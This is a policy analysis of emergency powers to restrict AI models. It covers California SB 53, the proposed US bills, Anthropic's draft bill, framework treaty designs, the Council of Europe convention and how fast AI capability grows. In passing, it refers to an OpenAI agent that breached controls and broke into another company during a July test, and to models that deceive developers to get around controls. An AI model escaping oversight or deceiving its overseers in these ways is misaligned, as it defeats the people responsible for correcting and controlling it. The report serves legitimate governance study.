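Under California's Senate Bill 53, a serious event can go unreported because of how the law defines reportable incidents. Developers must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agent injured nobody, so whether the breach was reportable depends on how one reads the second rule.

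These laws can shorten the time it takes to notice a problem. They don't let a state stop a model, a power California's advisers proposed in November.

### The proposals of November 2026

On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from experts he had convened in September. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the experts want the state to set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They also want it to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. Newsom had already signed two laws on independent auditors and told agencies to implement them quickly. The shutdown power remained a recommendation and would need new legislation.

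The next day three members of Congress, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill with safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It gives no procedure for that authority, and the sponsors were still asking for comments on the text.

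The FRONTIER Act is further along, but its sponsors disagree about it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, its emergency power would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, it would cover models still in development. The rest of the Act would start slowly, since a new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write each of three main sets of rules, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

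As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. That could have slowed some responses, since a similar bar on state workplace rules would have blocked Virginia's early COVID-19 standard. On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary that would keep stricter state laws, though no bill text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement.

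Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a private draft that Anthropic sent to members of Congress. The government could block a model only if the model threatened, in the near future, to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure over 50 people. The danger would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge to block a model, and all other agencies would lose any power to suspend one.

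The draft would have made the June order much harder to issue, which clearly benefits Anthropic. It would also meet Anthropic's stated objection to the order by requiring officials to show their evidence to a judge. A court stopped OSHA's vaccination standard within a day, so a hearing need not take long. Preparing proof that satisfies a judge would take longer.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a broader law, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. A fixed wait gives officials time to study a model without first having to prove it dangerous, but it also delays harmless models. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders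 want to go further and ban systems too powerful for people to control.

None of these federal proposals had become law by the start of December. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and Lieu wanted to pass it before the session ended. Bills that Congress does not pass by early January lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

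### Which triggers could officials meet today?

The table compares what officials would have to show before they could restrict a model. The last column is a judgment based on public evidence, and officials may know more.

| Power | Status, early December 2026 | Trigger for restricting a model | Could present evidence meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | In force, used in June | Commerce judges that foreign access is a security risk | Yes |
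| EU AI Act | In force | The Commission finds a restriction necessary and appropriate | Possibly, after an evaluation |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | A listed loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, outside testing | Not by the July breach, probably |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | In a House committee, under revision | Imminent catastrophic risk | Doubtful |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, shown to a judge | Doubtful |
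| SAFE AI Act | Outline only | Serious and immediate danger | Depends on the definition |
| California's recommendations | Not yet law | An emergency | Depends on the definition |

Commerce's trigger is the easiest to meet, and its drafters gave the least thought to AI. The Kill Switch Act's list of behaviours is the most precise of the proposed triggers, but nearly all the public evidence of such behaviour comes from tests, which the bill excludes. Under Amodei's outline, test results would themselves be grounds for blocking a model, so officials could act earlier but would also act on more false alarms.

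Baker Botts notes that no disclosed AI incident has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Officials could still use the power in Anthropic's draft, because it requires only a foreseeable risk of such harm. But they would have to persuade a judge with a forecast, which OSHA failed to do over asbestos.

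## Would a framework treaty on AI make a later response faster?

The powers over AI now in force belong to individual governments or the EU, and none reaches a company that develops a dangerous model in another country and keeps it there. Researchers have proposed an international framework convention to fill that gap, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a narrower one for signature in 2024. A convention modelled closely on the ozone treaties would probably not speed up a response much, because even the Montreal Protocol's quick procedure takes about a year and AI systems can change a great deal in that time. A treaty that fixed limits in advance could take effect within weeks, but only if governments agreed on how to measure a dangerous capability.

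### Two proposals

Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, compare a framework convention with a series of separate treaties that each settle one issue and create no institution to make more rules. They expect countries to split along political lines if they negotiate separate treaties. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety in terms that protected their lead, while a group led by China might agree on strict risk controls and shared benefits. A single convention with loosely worded duties on safety and shared benefits could keep both groups in the same agreement.

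They also see an advantage in making law in two steps. Regulators of a new technology face the Collingridge dilemma, in which they know too little early on to write good rules, and by the time they know enough, the technology is hard to change. A framework leaves the detailed rules until later, whereas a single detailed treaty is hard to amend and could lock in a mistake for decades.

Some of the drawbacks directly affect speed. Governments may treat vague duties as the most they have to do. Villalobos and Maas also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose a framework because they are deadlocked, so a protocol with real duties will be slow too. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The two protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity entered into force 10 and 21 years after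 the convention. But the Montreal Protocol entered into force only four months after the Vienna Convention.

These gaps are a rough guide at best. Nobody was negotiating the Paris Agreement in the 1990s, so most of its 22-year gap was not a delay. The four-month gap makes the ozone treaties look faster than they were, because the Vienna Convention had waited three and a half years for ratifications. Still, the first climate and biodiversity protocols each took about a decade.

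Villalobos and Maas therefore prefer a hybrid convention, with detailed duties where states already agree and vague ones elsewhere. They suggest banning highly advanced systems that could plan over long periods, might pursue goals their developers did not intend, or would be very easy to misuse. The convention would list protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps by set dates, and make access to members' markets depend on compliance. Verification would begin at once.

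This design may need more agreement than exists. As evidence of common ground, its proponents cite non-binding United Nations resolutions in favour of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and a growing view that some types of AI should be off limits. A government can support both and still oppose a ban on a particular model. Setting deadlines may not help much either, since WHO's members missed their own deadline for the annex on sharing pathogens.

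The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, has published a fuller design. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a convention to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks and make legitimate decisions about its future. It sketches nine possible protocols and recommends that states give early priority to one on global public safety. A core group could adopt that protocol first, although it should eventually apply everywhere. The assessed risk of an AI system would determine who may develop it.

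| Tier | Assessed global risk | Who may develop the system |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | Anyone, under whatever national rules apply |
| Two | Manageable | Holders of a licence that meets common standards, such as outside safety tests and strong cybersecurity |
| Three | Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory, so that companies and countries do not race |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody, until better safety methods lower the risk |

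Each government would have to prevent the development of unacceptable systems wherever it has effective control, and cooperate with inspections. A council would make political decisions, including where to set the thresholds. A scientific commission would assess risks, an agency would write standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. The joint laboratory would be the fifth institution.

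Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that governments look to other dangerous industries when choosing the thresholds. Nuclear plants, for example, must typically keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. Where scientists disagree about an AI system, the most conservative estimates would guide the decision. Suppose three teams put a system's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe at one in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. If the limit were one in 10,000, officials would ban the system based on the most conservative estimate, one in 1,000, though they would have allowed it based on the middle one. Officials could act sooner under this rule, but on weaker evidence, and one pessimistic team could block a harmless system.

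Two opposite futures illustrate how the protocol would work. If AI advances slowly and safety research succeeds, national rules would cover most systems. International rules would deal mainly with cybersecurity and the open release of models that could cause widespread harm. Few models would go to the joint laboratory and none would be banned. If AI advances quickly and nobody can reliably control it, licensing would have to stop members from building dangerous models and keep outsiders from getting the computing power to do so. Many of the most advanced systems would be confined to the joint laboratory, and even the laboratory would not train the most powerful models it could.

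The illustration does not show how long the move from the loose arrangement to the strict one would take, which is the main question for speed. The commission would update its assessments continually, so a type of system could move up a tier without a new treaty. But the proposal gives the council no deadline and no voting rule, and a council that worked by consensus could stall as the climate conference has. States would also have to build the laboratory, and until they did, tier three would in practice be a ban.

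### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the first binding international treaty on AI, a framework convention, for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them. They must also address the risks that other companies create, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Parties must set up ways to assess and reduce risks, and must consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban.

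Much of frontier AI falls outside the convention. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might cover OpenAI's July test, in which agents broke into another company, but only if that exception is read broadly. The exclusion for unreleased systems does not limit the duty to exchange information, which covers serious risks that arise in research.

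Villalobos and Maas criticise the convention for repeating duties that already exist in international law and for paying less attention to advanced models. They also list private companies among its exceptions, but this overstates the gap because parties must still do something about companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act.

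The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch government's Treaty Database record, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May, and it does not count as a member state. If four more signatories, including three member states, ratified in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027, almost 31 months after it opened for signature.

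Governments could add a safety protocol, since the preamble says that "further instruments" may supplement the convention. But unlike the Vienna Convention, this convention has no procedure for adopting protocols, and its conference of the parties cannot meet until it is in force. States could negotiate a protocol separately in the meantime, as they did for ozone.

A protocol would be more practical than an amendment, which takes effect only when every party has accepted it. If each of 21 parties had an independent 95 per cent chance (an invented figure) of accepting an amendment within three years, the chance that all would accept in that time would be 0.95²¹, or about 34 per cent.

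A useful safety protocol would have to cover unreleased models, which the parent convention mostly excludes, and include China, which has not signed the convention. Most protocols are open only to members of the parent treaty, as Villalobos and Maas point out, so China would normally have to join the convention first. States that did not help draft the convention can join only after it takes effect, and only with the parties' unanimous consent.

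### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November.

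An incident channel can help people notice and report a hazard, but it does not give anyone the power to restrict a model. The nearest precedent is the nuclear accident convention of 1986, which made notification a legal duty. Governments can set up a channel faster than a treaty, but they can also stop using it more easily.

Governments can share only what they know, so a channel between them depends on how quickly companies detect incidents and report them to their own governments. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, Washington could not have told Beijing who was responsible before OpenAI knew.

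### How closely does AI resemble ozone?

AI most resembles the ozone case in having few producers. Cass-Beggs and colleagues write that a small number of people in a handful of companies now make the main decisions about advanced AI. But the number of producers could grow quickly. A new CFC producer needed a chemical plant, whereas anyone who obtains the weights of a finished model can copy it. Cheaper computing or better algorithms would also let more groups train their own models.

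The quantity to control is harder to define for AI. Montreal's negotiators limited tonnes of listed chemicals, and a tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever makes it. The closest equivalent for AI is the computing power used in training, which the EU uses for its threshold. As algorithms improve, however, companies can train a more dangerous model with the same computing power. Regulators could test for dangerous capabilities directly, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that methods for assessing a system's risk are still in their infancy and that the technology for tracking how companies use computing power also needs much more research.

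Companies could replace CFCs because customers wanted cold refrigerators and did not care which gas cooled them. With AI, the dangerous ability is often the one that customers want. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help people repair them or exploit them. Stronger safeguards can partly separate the two uses, and a joint laboratory could share some of the benefits with countries that gave up their own development. But no company can yet sell a substitute that keeps the full benefit without the risk, so producers have less reason to support a ban than DuPont did.

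Villalobos and Maas's proposal to tie market access to compliance could play the same role as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Members could also refuse to sell advanced chips or cloud computing to outsiders. This would put strong pressure on a country with no AI industry of its own, but less on the United States or China, which have large home markets and their own developers. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, could take effect only once states with two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances had joined, so outsiders were more dependent on members than the reverse.

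Governments have begun joint scientific assessment of AI. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, participants supported a shared report on the safety of advanced AI, and an interim version appeared in May 2024. Ozone scientists could fly instruments into the Antarctic hole and measure the chlorine, but much of the dispute over AI is about systems that nobody has built, so measuring existing models can settle only part of it.

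### What a year's wait means

The two hazards differ most in speed. Production of the two main CFCs rose by about 7 per cent in 1983, a rate that would double it in ten years. A Montreal adjustment requires six months' notice and takes another six months to take effect, so one proposed today would bind in a year at the earliest. At the 1983 rate, CFC production would grow by about 7 per cent in that time.

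AI researchers often measure progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, in hours of a skilled person's work. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) estimates that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so if models could manage five-hour tasks when a government proposed a limit, they would manage 40-hour tasks when the limit took effect a year later.

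Other estimates of the doubling time differ. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives 4.2 months, using a stricter test that requires an 80 per cent success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), by METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, gives 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Growth in task length |
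|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 17-fold |
| Anthropic | About 4 months | 3.0 | 8-fold |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4.2 months | 2.9 | 7-fold |
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | Nearly 4-fold |

The trend may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. A model that can handle tasks eight times as long is also not necessarily eight times as dangerous. Even so, on the slowest of these estimates, a limit written for today's models would first apply to models that handle tasks almost four times as long. In practice the wait would be nearer 14 months, and task length would grow 11-fold in that time on Anthropic's estimate.

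### Limits agreed in advance

States could avoid most of this wait by agreeing on the restriction before anyone needs it. A protocol would list certain capabilities, a test for each and the restriction that follows. It might then work like this:

1. A company that plans a training run above a stated size notifies the agency and gives its evaluators access.
2. The evaluators run the listed tests during development and before release.
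3. If the model reaches a listed level, the restriction applies after a short fixed period.
4. Any party can ask the council to lift the restriction, but lifting it takes a vote.

As with tacit acceptance in shipping, a reluctant state would then have to gather votes to remove the rule, so delay would keep it in place. If the tests and notice took six weeks (a hypothetical figure), the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by about a quarter in that time, on Anthropic's estimate.

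The EU's computing threshold already works this way for lighter duties. The tiers that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose would work almost the same way if the commission's assessment took effect automatically and stood unless the council reversed it.

A protocol could also let the agency impose a temporary limit lasting perhaps 90 days, which would lapse unless the council confirmed it. The American orders on new drugs work much like this and took effect about 40 days after notice. States have been reluctant to give an international body such power, and even in an emergency WHO's head can only make recommendations.

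Villalobos and Maas suggest that if states cannot agree on full verification, they could start with a basic system, which the conference of the parties could then develop without a new protocol.

Each member would also need the power under its own law to enforce a limit from the day it applied. The new chemical weapons rules needed no ratification but took effect in Canada eight months late, and the American bills that would provide such a power for AI have not passed. Unless domestic law is ready, a fast treaty would only move the delay to national parliaments.

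### Objections and replies

Governments might sign a vague convention, announce that they had dealt with AI and lose the political will for a stronger treaty. Villalobos and Maas cite research that partly blames the climate convention's lack of concrete duties for the slow cuts in emissions. The ozone negotiators, however, soon followed their convention with binding controls. States could refuse to open an AI convention for signature until a safety protocol was ready, but that approach has held up the whole Pandemic Agreement. It seems better to negotiate the two in parallel and let a core group of states adopt the protocol first.

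A limit set too early may also be too low, which would restrict harmless models, or too high, which might encourage companies to build right up to it. The tests may fail too. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a treaty limit of 40 hours would have had no dependable test. States could reduce these problems by using several tests and letting the scientific commission revise them unless enough members objected. They could also keep the automatic consequence mild, such as outside evaluation and a short delay to release, and leave bans to a vote.

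The major powers may stay out of a framework treaty. The European Parliament has called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU in a leading role, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The EU can influence foreign companies that want to sell in its market, but it cannot stop an American or Chinese laboratory from building a model for its own government. A treaty that began with the United States and China would cover many of the leading developers. But those two countries would give up the most by accepting limits, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues warn that rivalry between states could make AI development more secretive and tolerant of risk.

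Both countries signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the risks of advanced AI, and have now agreed to an incident channel. A binding duty to report incidents and announce large training runs would be a modest next step. Governments tend to agree fastest on duties that require little of them, as they did after Chernobyl.
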